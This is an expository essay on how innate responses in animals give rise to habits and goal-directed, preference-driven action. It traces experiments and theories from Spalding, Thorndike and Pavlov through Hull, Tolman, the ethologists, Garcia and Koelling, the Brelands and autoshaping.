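# How instinct can give rise to learned, preference-driven action, and the learning mechanisms this requires

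## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Animals begin life with unlearned responses, and many later act for the sake of outcomes they have learned about. How animals get from one to the other is an old problem in psychology, and biologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists have also worked on it.

Much of the evidence comes from simple laboratory situations. In one, a hungry rat sits in a box with a lever. When the rat presses the lever, a pump sends a drop of sugar solution into a cup, and the rat drinks it. After a few sessions, the rat presses the lever often.

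The rat may want the sugar and have learned how to get it, but watching it can't establish this, because at least three other causes could produce the same movement. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, point out that an innate approach response, a conditioned response, a habit and a goal-directed action can look almost identical, although what controls them differs considerably. Yin, Ostlund and Balleine (2008) make the same point about lever pressing in *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens*.

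### Four explanations of one lever press

A rat can press the lever before it has learned anything. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning* describes how a rat new to the box explores it, climbing on things and burrowing under them in search of food. If some sugar solution has splashed near the lever, the smell may draw the rat to that wall, where it puts its paws on whatever sticks out and pushes the lever down. This press is part of an innate approach response to the smell of food, and the sugar that follows is not why the rat pressed.

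Now suppose the rat learns only that the lever goes with sugar. Because the experimenter has arranged for presses to produce sugar, the rat regularly sees the lever up close just before it drinks. The lever can then become a signal for sugar, and the rat may approach and paw at it much as it would food. This would make the press a conditioned response. Such signals trigger responses automatically, regardless of what the responses produce, and *Reframing dopamine* (2023) treats this as the defining feature of conditioned responses. The rat could therefore keep pressing without ever having learned that pressing produces anything.

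A habit is also learned, but the rat learns something different. Each time it presses and then drinks, the sugar strengthens a link between the situation (this box, this lever) and the movement of pressing. Once the link is strong enough, the situation triggers the movement, and the sugar is no longer part of what causes the press. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as behaviours that cues evoke automatically and that the animal performs without the goal "in mind". Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, writes that what comes before a habit determines it, whereas a goal-directed action depends on what comes after it and on how much that is worth.

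The last possibility is the obvious explanation, that the rat presses the lever because it expects pressing to produce sugar and it currently values sugar. It would have no reason to press if it had no use for sugar, or if it craved sugar but had never connected it with the lever. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes such subjects as choosing actions because they think those actions lead to outcomes they currently desire.

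Behaviours other than lever pressing can be ambiguous in the same way. Yin and colleagues give the example of monkeys that lick a spout when a stimulus signals juice. A monkey might lick because it believes it must lick to get the juice, or the stimulus might simply trigger the licking. They add that even the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, the textbook case of an automatic response, could in principle have been a deliberate attempt to make the food easier to swallow. To tell such cases apart, experimenters have to change what an action leads to, or what its outcome is worth to the animal, and see whether the behaviour adjusts accordingly.

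### Terms

A **reflex** is a simple response that a particular stimulus reliably triggers, such as the knee jerk, or the rat's licking and swallowing when sugar solution touches its tongue. The term is less precise than it sounds. *The psychology of volition* (2013) observes that people can choose to blink but cannot stop the blink that follows a puff of air to the eye, so the same movement can be a reflex or a voluntary act. Prochazka (2000) and four co-authors tried to decide whether the distinction between reflex and voluntary action has any scientific basis, and produced five quite different analyses.

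An **instinct** is an organised pattern of behaviour, typical of a species, that appears without teaching or reward. *A critique of pure learning* (2019) gives the examples of spiders, which are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts, which walk within hours of birth. The rat's search for food and its avoidance of the smell of fox urine may also be instincts.

Hunger is a **drive**, an internal state that makes certain behaviour more likely. Nobody observes a drive directly. An experimenter withholds food, sees the rat work harder and posits hunger to explain the change, which is why Burton and Balleine call drive a hypothetical construct in their glossary. Hunger could raise the rate of pressing under any of the four explanations, by making the smell of sugar more attractive, making the rat respond more strongly to signals, invigorating a habit or making sugar worth more. So if a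 hungry rat presses more than a well-fed one, that alone does not show that it is pressing for the sugar.

**Classical conditioning**, also called Pavlovian conditioning, is learning that one event predicts another, so that the first comes to trigger a response. Food makes a dog salivate without any training, so psychologists call the food an unconditioned stimulus and the salivation an unconditioned response. If a bell regularly precedes the food, the bell becomes a conditioned stimulus, and the salivation it produces is a conditioned response. In the rat's box, the click of the pump could be a conditioned stimulus. Some conditioned responses suit the particular thing the signal predicts, such as licking when the signal predicts a liquid. Others are more general. The main one is approach, as a rat can learn to move towards a signal for food or a signal for water. Observers can most easily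 mistake these general responses for purposeful action.

In **instrumental conditioning**, what the animal does determines what it gets. The lever box is instrumental because the rat gets no sugar unless it presses. But the term describes the experimenter's setup, which doesn't determine what the rat learns. The rat might learn only that levers go with sugar. Yin and colleagues therefore insist on classifying a response by the relationship that controls it, and they complain that researchers often claim to study goal-directed behaviour without checking whether the behaviour is directed at a goal.

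A **habit** is a learned response that a situation triggers, regardless of the outcome's current value. A **goal-directed action** is one that an agent performs because it expects an outcome from the action and currently values that outcome. "Expects" and "values" describe mental states, so a reader may reasonably ask what justifies applying them to a rat. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria, which *GOALIATH* (2021), a paper on theories of goals, restates. The animal must show evidence of knowing how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and of wanting the outcome (the desire criterion). Heyes and Dickinson defended these criteria as practically useful, not as a logical proof. As with any scientific hypothesis, a determined sceptic can always preserve a rival explanation by changing some background assumption.

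Habits are harder to demonstrate than goal-directed actions. If a rat presses a lever less once its sugar reward has lost its value, that is evidence that the value mattered. If the rat keeps pressing as before, the action may be a habit, but the rat may also have failed to notice the change, or the change may have been too small to matter. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) warns that although most theories define habits clearly, demonstrating that a given action is a habit is "not straightforward".

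Finally, a **preference** is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice among actions and can change with experience. Testing for one requires at least two outcomes, such as sugar solution from one lever and food pellets from another. Counting a rat's presses is not enough, because a stronger habit of pressing the sugar lever would also raise that lever's count. The rat must be choosing between the levers because of what each one yields. Preference-driven action must therefore meet a stricter standard than learned behaviour, and showing it requires ruling out other explanations for the presses.

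### Three questions in one

"How can instinct give rise to learned, preference-driven action?" contains three questions, and an answer to one of them leaves the others open.

1. **Can innate responses plus learning yield action for an outcome at all?** A sceptic might hold that training only ever attaches old responses to new signals, or strengthens some movements at the expense of others. The rat would then be a bundle of conditioned responses and habits that happens to look purposeful. To answer the sceptic, someone has to show an animal acting on what it expects and values, and also explain how an animal that started out with reflexes, instincts and drives could come to do so.

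2. **Which kinds of learning does this take?** There are at least three candidates: learning to predict events, learning which actions produce which outcomes, and learning what outcomes are worth. A rat with only the first could anticipate sugar at the click of the pump but would have no way of knowing that it could make the pump click. Adding the second would give it the means to get sugar, without settling whether sugar is worth getting. It is tempting to assume that evolution settles that part, since sugar feeds a hungry animal, but this may be wrong. A rat might have to find out what sugar is worth to it when hungry, and it might also come to value things that evolution never provided for. Nor is it obvious that the three kinds of learning need separate mechanisms, as one mechanism might do more than one of these jobs.

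3. **Can learning change the innate part itself?** Imagine a rat that stops avoiding the smell of fox after long exposure to it. Perhaps the aversion has gone. Or perhaps the aversion is intact and the rat has learned something else that overrides it, in which case the old response could return when circumstances change. The same doubt applies to innate values: experience might alter how much sweetness itself matters to an animal, or only which sweet things it seeks and how.

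Researchers who study learning machines ask the same question because a designer can fix some responses and values in advance but cannot program the right act for every situation. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (2015) compares this limit to the inflexibility of innate responses in animals. The researchers want to know whether a system that starts with fixed values and then learns will only repeat what training strengthened or will act to bring about outcomes, and if so, which outcomes.

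### What "innate" means here

All three questions depend on the word "innate", which many philosophers and biologists distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) treats "instinct" as an older word for an innate psychological trait. That word was already disputed in 1895, when the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan collected his contemporaries' statements about instinct and found that they contradicted one another on almost every point. Some writers held that instincts were unconscious, and others that consciousness was their distinguishing feature. Some thought humans had the fewest instincts of any animal, while William James thought humans had the most.

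The word "innate" causes trouble partly because it is used for several different properties. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* (2017) separates three uses of "innate behaviour": behaviour that does not depend on experience, behaviour that is rigid in form, and behaviour that related species share. People who find one of these properties tend to assume the others. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (2012) gives the example of someone who infers that a trait is innate because it is an adaptation, and therefore that it develops without learning. The paper calls this inference highly unreliable. Psychologists usually contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists usually contrast it with "acquired". These terms are not equivalent because, as *Innateness* points out, a scratch is acquired but not learned.

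The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman made the best-known case against the concept of instinct in 1953. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* discusses two of his objections. The first is that calling a behaviour instinctive discourages people from asking how it develops, when every behaviour develops through interaction between an organism and its surroundings. The second is that people wrongly infer from one supposedly instinctive property that a behaviour has the others. Dhein accepts a good deal of this but argues that the first objection applies only to research on development. A researcher can study which nerve circuits make an adult toad shoot out its tongue without asking how the behaviour developed.

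Dhein's reply seems right, if incomplete, and it suggests using the word "innate" narrowly. Here, a response or a value is innate if it appears in an animal without training or reward for it. *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions* (2020) takes a similar definition from the philosopher Richard Samuels, in which an innate trait tends to emerge spontaneously, without relying on learning. The definition used here allows the womb, the nest and ordinary nutrition to shape the trait. It also allows the trait to change later in life, which matters for the third question because if "innate" meant "unchangeable", no experiment could show learning altering an innate response.

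## Instinct, the conditioned reflex and the law of effect, 1873–1943

In the early 1870s some leading British psychologists doubted that animals had instincts. A chick that seemed able to find its way around a few hours after hatching might have learned to do so in those hours, unobserved. The naturalist Douglas Spalding tested this by keeping chicks from seeing until he was ready to watch them. He chose eggs that were beginning to crack, broke off a piece of shell and drew a small hood over each chick's head before its eyes had opened. After one to three days he took off the hood, often on a table covered with white paper where he had put a few insects, and timed what the chick did.

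Spalding's *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted in 1902) describes twenty chicks. Almost all sat still for several minutes, as if the light had stunned them. But many were following insects with their eyes within two minutes, and within two to fifteen minutes they pecked at a speck or an insect, never missing by more than a hair's breadth. They usually needed five or six strikes to seize and swallow it. Spalding also kept nine chicks in a dark bag for their first day or two, then put them down near a box with a hen hidden inside. They ran straight towards her call, which they had never heard before.

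Spalding's chicks hatched with the skill of pecking, but they still had to learn what was worth pecking. Thirsty chicks did not recognise water when they saw it. Every chick tried eating its own droppings and stopped after one or two attempts. Most were wary of bees, but became reliably so only after a bee had stung them.

### Instinct plus memory

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James used observations like these to argue that experience changes instinctive action. He started from the usual definition of an instinctive act, which is that it produces an end the animal does not foresee. A cat chases a mouse because it is built to chase that sort of running thing, and it needs no idea of survival. But in an animal with memory, James argued, such an act "must cease to be 'blind' after being once repeated". A hen sitting on her first eggs knows nothing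 of chicks. By her second clutch she has seen the first hatch, so she must have some expectation of chicks, and this encourages her to sit. A rat that has escaped from a trap remembers it, and the memory cancels the impulse to take the bait.

In an early proposal for how instinct could lead to desire, instinct produces an act the first time, the animal remembers the result, and from then on it acts at least partly for the sake of that result.

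James offered little evidence for it. The hen would probably sit a second time without any memory of chicks, since he notes in his chapter that broody hens sit even where there are no eggs. The rat's caution doesn't require foresight either. James gave a simpler explanation, that an object that triggers one impulse can become a sign of something that triggers the opposite impulse, and the two then compete. Bait that has become a sign of the trap could frighten the rat without the rat picturing what would happen if it took the bait.

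Even if the hen expects chicks, she may remember only that they came after sitting, without knowing that sitting produced them. James also wrote of expecting "something desired" without saying where the desire came from. His hen only repeats what instinct already made her do. On his account, expectation can strengthen or block an instinctive act, but he did not explain how an animal could come to perform an act that was never instinctive.

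James described a second route, from instinct to habit. Spalding had kept three chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and when he uncovered them they fled from him in terror, although a day earlier they would have run to him. James concluded that an instinct to follow ripens first and soon fades, and that an instinct of fear replaces it. A chick that has followed a person in its first days keeps the habit, which stops the later fear from attaching to people. James thought that most instincts exist to start habits and fade once they have done so. That could explain why a grown animal has fixed attachments to one mate, one burrow or one diet, but it doesn't show that the animal compares the alternatives and prefers what it has.

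### Selection by satisfaction

Lloyd Morgan hatched chicks in an incubator and found their aim good, but not as good as Spalding had reported. *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* describes an eighteen-hour-old chick that needed five attempts to seize its first piece of egg white. The chicks pecked at almost anything, including sand, buttons, the capital letters on a newspaper, each other's eyes and a burning cigarette end. Morgan gave them small worms along with cinnabar moth caterpillars, which are black and yellow and distasteful to most birds. At first the chicks treated both with the same timid curiosity. Then they picked both up, dropped the caterpillar at once and swallowed the worm. After a few more encounters, they snapped up worms on sight and ignored the caterpillars.

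Morgan proposed that a chick repeats a successful response because it gives satisfaction, and drops a response that gives none. In this case learning only narrowed an innate response, since the chicks already pecked at everything and came to peck at less. One chick, Blackie, also learned to escape from his pen. While pecking at its newspaper wall, he happened to pull down a corner, and he stepped out through the gap. Morgan put him back and he did it again. Morgan then put him at the far end of the pen, and after three or four minutes Blackie wandered over, pulled down the same corner and got out. Morgan thought the chick had associated the idea of pecking at that corner with the idea of walking out.

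Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, thought this credited animals with too much. He also distrusted stories about clever animals, because nobody writes to a scientific magazine about the hundreds of dogs that get lost and never find their way home. His *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprints experiments he first published in 1898, describes putting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in view outside. The door of each box opened when the cat performed a simple act, such as pulling a wire loop or pressing a lever.

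A young cat placed in one of Thorndike's boxes for the first time tried to squeeze through gaps, bit the bars, thrust its paws through openings and clawed at anything loose. Thorndike considered these movements instinctive reactions to confinement or hunger. Eventually one of them caught the loop that opened the door, and the cat got out and ate. According to Thorndike, the resulting pleasure "stamped in" the connection between the inside of that box and the successful movement, while the unsuccessful movements gradually dropped out. After enough trials, the cat clawed the loop as soon as it was put in the box.

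The times fit this description. One cat, which Thorndike numbered 12, took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, then 30, 90, 60 and 15, and after many more ups and downs it took 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth. If it had understood the loop after its first success, its times should have fallen at once and stayed low. (In the easiest boxes a single success was sometimes enough.)

With another box, Thorndike watched the cat and pulled the front away only when it licked or scratched itself. The cats learned to do this even though licking has no sensible connection to escape, but they learned slowly for so simple an act. Over later trials the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out, and Thorndike said he did not know why.

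Thorndike later generalised the result as the **law of effect**. Responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation in which the animal made them, and responses closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected with it. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. This keeps the law from being circular, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the state strengthens responses. An experimenter can identify what satisfies a cat by watching it in one setting, and then predict what will teach it in another. Timing also matters. Thorndike thought a cat would quickly learn to work a button if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if it opened five hundred seconds later.

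On this theory, the cat acquires a habit that contains nothing about food. Thorndike argued for this with an experiment on entering the box. Three cats repeatedly went in through the door, let themselves out and ate fish, and all three began going in on their own, the earliest on the 18th trial and the latest on the 37th. He dropped three others in through a hole in the top, and none went in by itself, even after 50 to 75 trials. Both groups had equal opportunity to connect being in the box with fish, so Thorndike concluded that the thought of being inside could not make a cat go in, and that the cat had to have made the movement itself.

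The experiment is weaker than Thorndike thought. The cats he dropped into the box had learned that being there led to fish, but not that they could get in by themselves, so even a cat that wanted fish and reasoned well might not have tried the hole. His other results are also hard to reconcile with his theory. Before feeding his cats, he clapped and announced that he must feed them, then waited ten seconds and brought the fish to the cage. After thirty to sixty repetitions, the cats climbed the wire at the announcement, before he had moved. He thought the signal most likely reminded them of what came next, and he accepted that animals probably have some mental images. Yet by 1911 he denied that the idea of a result could by itself produce an act, in animals or in people.

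### New signals for old responses

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov began studying learning through his work on digestion. He and his students noticed that waving food in front of a dog made its gastric juice flow, according to the history *Ivan Pavlov conditioned reflexes and experimental neuroses*. For the experiments in Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), they measured saliva after an operation that moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's cheek. The dog stood in a soundproofed room with the experimenter outside, because even the experimenter's blink could distract it.

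In one series of experiments, Pavlov's group started a metronome and then fed a dog. After several pairings, they played the metronome alone. The dog began to salivate after nine seconds and produced eleven drops of saliva in forty-five seconds, while licking its lips and turning towards the place where food usually arrived. This was classical conditioning, whereas the learning in Thorndike's box experiments was instrumental.

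The order of events turned out to be critical. Krestovnikov, who worked with Pavlov, sounded a buzzer a few seconds after giving a dog food, and after 374 repetitions the buzzer still had no effect. When he sounded it before the food, one pairing was enough. Co-occurrence alone was therefore insufficient, and the signal had to come first. (Later formulas for conditioning try to say how much the animal learns from each pairing.)

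One of Pavlov's most useful findings for the present question came from an experiment by another researcher, Zitovich, who took puppies from their mother and fed them only milk for a long time. When they were a few months old, he showed them bread and meat, and they did not salivate. The sight or smell of these foods made them salivate only after they had eaten them several times. Food in the mouth produces saliva from birth, but the sight of meat does so only after learning, just as the sound of the metronome does. A dog that drools at the sight of a steak is therefore showing a conditioned reflex, even though the response looks like instinct.

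A dog that had recently eaten formed food reflexes very slowly or not at all. Burton and Balleine cite later evidence that young rats look for food when hungry only after they have eaten while hungry.

Conditioning could even suppress a strong innate reaction. Eroféeva, also in Pavlov's group, used a powerful electric current on a dog's skin as the signal for food. The dog came to salivate and turn towards the food, with no defensive movements and no appreciable change in pulse or breathing. The procedure failed when the current passed through skin directly over bone. Pavlov took this to mean that a signal of sufficiently grave injury takes priority over food. He described the successful cases as diverting the nerve impulse from one path to another. On that account the old path might well have remained, so the experiment doesn't show that learning abolished the defensive reflex.

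### Hull's single drive

There now seemed to be two kinds of learning, and the American psychologist Clark Hull wanted to derive both from one set of principles. His larger aim was to show that purposive behaviour could follow from mechanical laws. He complained that people on both sides of that argument had announced their conclusions without deriving them. His *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937) therefore set out six postulates and deduced thirteen theorems from them, as in geometry. The first theorem treated Pavlov's reflexes and Thorndike's connections as special cases of one process, differing only in the timing of stimuli and responses. Roughly, a stimulus becomes linked to whatever response is occurring around the time of a reward. For Pavlov's dog that response is salivation, which the food itself produces, and for Thorndike's cat it is the pull on the loop just before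 the food.

Hull's mature theory, which he published in 1943, added an account of why food is a reward. Hunger, thirst, pain and other needs all raise a single internal quantity, drive. A fall in drive strengthens the link between the current stimulus and the current response, and, in Burton and Balleine's summary, a rise weakens it. A strong link isn't enough to produce behaviour, however, because the animal also needs some drive. Hull multiplied the two:

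response strength = habit strength × drive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat has a habit strength of 0.6 for pressing a lever and 0.2 for scratching at the wall. When it is very hungry, its drive is 1.0. Multiplying each habit strength by drive gives response strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, so the rat mostly presses. When it is half as hungry, the response strengths fall to 0.3 and 0.1, so it does both less vigorously but still presses more than it scratches. If it has no needs, its drive is zero and it does neither, although it keeps both habits. Drive scales both responses equally, so habit strength determines which is stronger.

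Suppose instead that the rat has eaten all it wants but is thirsty, with a drive of 0.5. Pressing has a strength of 0.3, the same as when the rat was half-hungry, so the theory predicts that a thirsty rat will press a lever that has only ever given it food. A rat that is both thirsty and hungry should press even harder.

These odd predictions held up to a point. Burton and Balleine report that responses animals had learned when hungry persisted when experimenters made them thirsty instead, and grew stronger when experimenters added thirst or even a mild foot shock to the hunger. Beyond that point both effects collapsed. Hull had a partial defence. Hunger and thirst produce different internal sensations, and a response could become linked to those of hunger, so a thirsty rat would lack one of the triggers for pressing. But relying on these separate sensations leaves less for a single general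 drive to explain.

### Acting for something not yet there

These principles explain a great deal of behaviour. An innate response could acquire new triggers, as when a dog salivates to a metronome, and an animal could learn a response to a situation for which it had none, if it first made the movement by chance. But Thorndike and Hull could not easily explain a rat that presses a lever because it expects sugar. Hull's equation has terms for the habit and the drive, but none for the sugar. On their account, if someone replaced the sugar with something the rat disliked, the rat's next press should be as vigorous as ever, because only the consequences of further presses could weaken the link between the lever and pressing it.

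Hull knew that animals seem to strive for goals, and he wanted to derive that too. He proposed that small parts of the response to food, such as slight licking or salivating, become conditioned to cues that come before the food. The rat licks a little at the start of a maze, and the sensations this produces can become stimuli for running. The rat's apparent expectation of food would then be another stimulus in a chain of stimuli and responses.

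Edward Tolman, another American psychologist, thought that animals really did have expectations. He drew on Wallace Craig's 1918 theory of appetite. As Dhein describes it, an appetite is a state that keeps an animal agitated until it receives a particular stimulus, and learning can make the animal's search for that stimulus more effective. Instinct fixes what ends the search, but how the animal searches can change. This allows for the animal to learn about its surroundings without any reward, and Tolman looked for evidence that it does.

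Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known experiment in 1930. Hungry rats ran a complicated maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time and steadily made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food there and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second, then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the first group. They could hardly have learned the whole maze from one reward, so they must have learned much of it during the ten days without food. Tolman called this **latent learning**. If he was right, the rats could learn the maze without reward but needed reward to make them use what they knew.

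Hull replied that the rats had received some reward during the first ten days. They were taken out of the maze when they reached the end, and escaping from it might have reduced drive a little and built up weak habits of turning the right way. This did not explain why they later improved so much, because in the 1943 theory a small reward could build only a weak habit. In the final version of his theory, in 1952, Hull made the size of the reward a separate multiplier, called incentive. Suppose the habit strengths for a right and a wrong turn are 0.30 and 0.20, and drive is 1.0. With an incentive of 0.1, the response strengths are 0.03 and 0.02. These are so close that the rat often takes the wrong turn because of random fluctuation, which Hull's theory also included. When food appears and incentive rises to 1.0, the strengths become 0.30 and 0.20, and the rat makes far fewer errors the next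 day.

This explains the result, although Hull had to change his theory to get there. Tolman never said precisely how a rat's knowledge of a maze makes it move, and Edwin Guthrie, a rival theorist, joked that Tolman had left the rat buried in thought. The maze experiment could not show whether Hull or Tolman was right. With one food at the end of one maze, a rat that expects food there and a rat whose habits have all received the same boost will both suddenly start making the right turns.

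## Innate responses that guide or override reward, 1950–1986

While Hull and Tolman argued about rats in mazes, European zoologists were studying what animals do without training. Two of them, Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, founded ethology. Their classic example was a greylag goose retrieving an egg. When a sitting goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her breast, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from rolling away. If Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away once she had started, she stopped the sideways movements but went on pulling her bill back to the nest.

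They called the sight of the egg a **releasing stimulus** and the pull a **fixed action pattern**, a movement typical of the species that, once triggered, runs to its end in much the same form. The goose keeps pulling even when there is nothing to retrieve, although anyone watching her retrieve a real egg would think she was pulling in order to get it back.

Longer sequences can also look goal-directed when they aren't. *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* (Verplanck, 1955) describes how a male stickleback courts a female full of eggs. He zigzags towards her, then swims to the entrance of his nest. If she doesn't follow, he goes back and repeats the sequence until she does. He seems to be trying to bring her to the nest, but he would behave the same way if the sight of her simply triggered another zigzag.

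Lorenz also proposed a theory of motivation in which each instinct has its own store of energy, whereas Hull had proposed one drive for all needs. Each store is like a tank that slowly fills until a releasing stimulus opens a valve. If the tank gets full enough, the behaviour can occur without a stimulus. Lorenz had watched a well-fed tame starling go through the motions of catching, killing and swallowing flies when there were no flies. On his theory, the bird hunted because it had not hunted lately, and its need for food played little part.

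Instinct in this sense leaves room for learning. Timberlake (2001) recounts how Tinbergen changed the landmarks around the burrows of digger wasps and found that a wasp leaving a newly dug burrow memorises where the entrance lies among nearby objects, then uses them to find its way back. The wasp's instinctive routine determines when it learns and what it learns about, but it has to learn the particular location from experience.

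### How an instinct develops

In 1953 Lehrman attacked Lorenz's account of instinct, which drew a sharp line between inherited and learned behaviour. In Dhein's reconstruction, Lehrman argued that this line implies some behaviour develops without any contribution from the environment, which he thought very unlikely.

Pecking in chicks was one of Lehrman's examples. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in the shell and seen the heartbeat move the embryo's head up and down days before the embryo nodded by itself. Later the embryo opened its bill as it nodded and swallowed the fluid that entered. Spalding's hoods kept his chicks from seeing, but the chicks had already gone through these stages in the egg. Lehrman argued that someone should ask how pecking develops, without claiming that chicks learn it in the egg.

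Jack Hailman asked that question about laughing gulls in the 1960s. A gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's red bill, and the parent then brings up food. Newly hatched chicks pecked at a model of a bill before they had ever been rewarded for pecking, but they missed more often than they hit. After a couple of days in the nest, most of their pecks landed, while chicks that Hailman kept in the dark were less accurate. Young chicks also pecked at crude models about as readily as at realistic ones, but older chicks favoured models that looked like their own parents. Experience therefore improved the chicks' aim and narrowed their choice of target.

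In **imprinting**, an animal learns from experience nearly everything about what it will follow. Spalding's chicks had followed him if they saw him early enough, and Lorenz became famous for goslings that followed him. In its first days, a gosling innately tends to follow a conspicuous moving thing, which in nature is almost always its mother. If that thing is a person, the gosling follows the person and may ignore other geese. Its innate bias selects what it will learn about but doesn't specify what its mother looks like.

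*Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chicks that spent their first four days in a virtual room with one moving object and imprinted on it. When the object later went out of sight, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen it should have been behind, although they had never seen one thing hide another. In the main experiment, chicks saw thousands of examples in which hidden objects did not stay where they should have, but still behaved as if hidden objects would stay there. Early experience determined which object the chicks wanted to be near, but did not change where they expected to find it.

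Imprinting can also create a reward. Neil Peterson reported in 1960 that ducklings would learn to peck a disk if pecking brought the object they had imprinted on into view. The pecking may have been only a habit, but evolution could not have made that particular object rewarding in advance. (Some theorists have since used imprinting as a model of how people acquire values.)

### Which things an animal can connect

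American psychologists mostly studied rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking small lit disks called keys. Their central assumption, according to Domjan (2015) in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, was that the principles of learning are universal and can be discovered with any standard set-up. If so, it should hardly matter which signal an experimenter pairs with which consequence, or which response they reward.

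John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation, which seemed to have little effect on his rats except to make them drink less in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles. They drank normally from glass in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a faint taste, which the rats had connected with feeling ill.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared taste with light and noise as cues for illness and for shock. Rats drank saccharin-sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. After several sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked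 rats did the reverse.

The crossover makes this result hard to explain away. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, both groups should have avoided the taste more. If illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided everything more. According to Garcia (1981), several journals nevertheless rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, while illness made them avoid a certain taste.

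The original experiment lacked control groups, so it could not rule out that illness makes rats wary of any new taste, and shock makes them wary of any new light or noise, without the rats connecting the two events. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. A shock made rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises immediately afterwards, but not five minutes later.

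Miller and Domjan then paired a light or a taste once with illness or shock, and gave each rat the other punishment the next day, so that all the conditioned rats had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness and a light that had preceded shock. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations. This seems to settle the matter, at least under these conditions, though other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, using quite different procedures.

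Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows it by four to six hours, though Thorndike had expected a delay of several minutes to prevent learning. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over such delays in other situations.

Robert Bolles made a similar argument about responses in 1970. Rats often learn within a few trials to jump out of a box to avoid a shock. They take longer to learn to run back and forth between two compartments, and many never learn to press a lever to avoid a shock, even though they readily press one for food. These differences are puzzling if any response that prevents pain grows stronger.

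Bolles argued that a frightened rat does little except flee, freeze or fight. He called these responses **species-specific defence reactions**. A rat can quickly learn to avoid shock if one of these reactions works, and punishment then suppresses the ones that don't. Lever pressing is hard to learn because the rat must do something other than these reactions while it is afraid. Bolles also doubted that wild animals could learn their defences by trial and error, since a mouse that had to learn that owls are dangerous would probably be killed before it could.

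### Animals that stopped doing what paid

Keller and Marian Breland knew the theory of reward well, having studied under B. F. Skinner, the leading American behaviourist. They then went into business training animals for zoos, fairs and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

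The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. It learned to pick up a coin easily, but when it had to drop the coin in the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds. Once the raccoon had to deposit two coins for each piece of food, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing got worse over time, though it brought no reward, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

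Pigs had a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly, but after some weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, so they made them hungrier, but the problem grew worse. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough to eat.

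Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and pigs root for food, so the Brelands concluded that both animals were treating the coins as food. They called this **instinctive drift**, meaning that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Hull's theory has trouble explaining the pigs' behavior. Carrying began as the stronger response, and the theory predicts that more hunger would multiply the strength of carrying and rooting equally, so carrying should have remained stronger.

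The Brelands were reporting on their business, and their paper has few numbers and no control groups. Some pigs may have enjoyed rooting and preferred it to a quicker meal, but that is harder to believe of a pig that is going hungry. It also doesn't explain why the rooting took weeks to appear, when the pigs could have rooted at the coins from the start.

Classical conditioning does explain the delay. Every time a pig earned food, it had just handled a coin, so the coin gradually became a signal for food and began to trigger the pig's responses to food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) interpreted instinctive drift this way. In their account, behaviour closely linked to food starts before the food arrives, in the presence of things that used to be neutral. They connected instinctive drift with a discovery about pigeons.

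### Pecking that costs the pigeon its food

Experimenters used to train a pigeon to peck a key by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck, a procedure called shaping. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins skipped the shaping. They lit the key for a few seconds and then delivered grain below it, whatever the pigeon did. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials, and that most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called this **autoshaping**.

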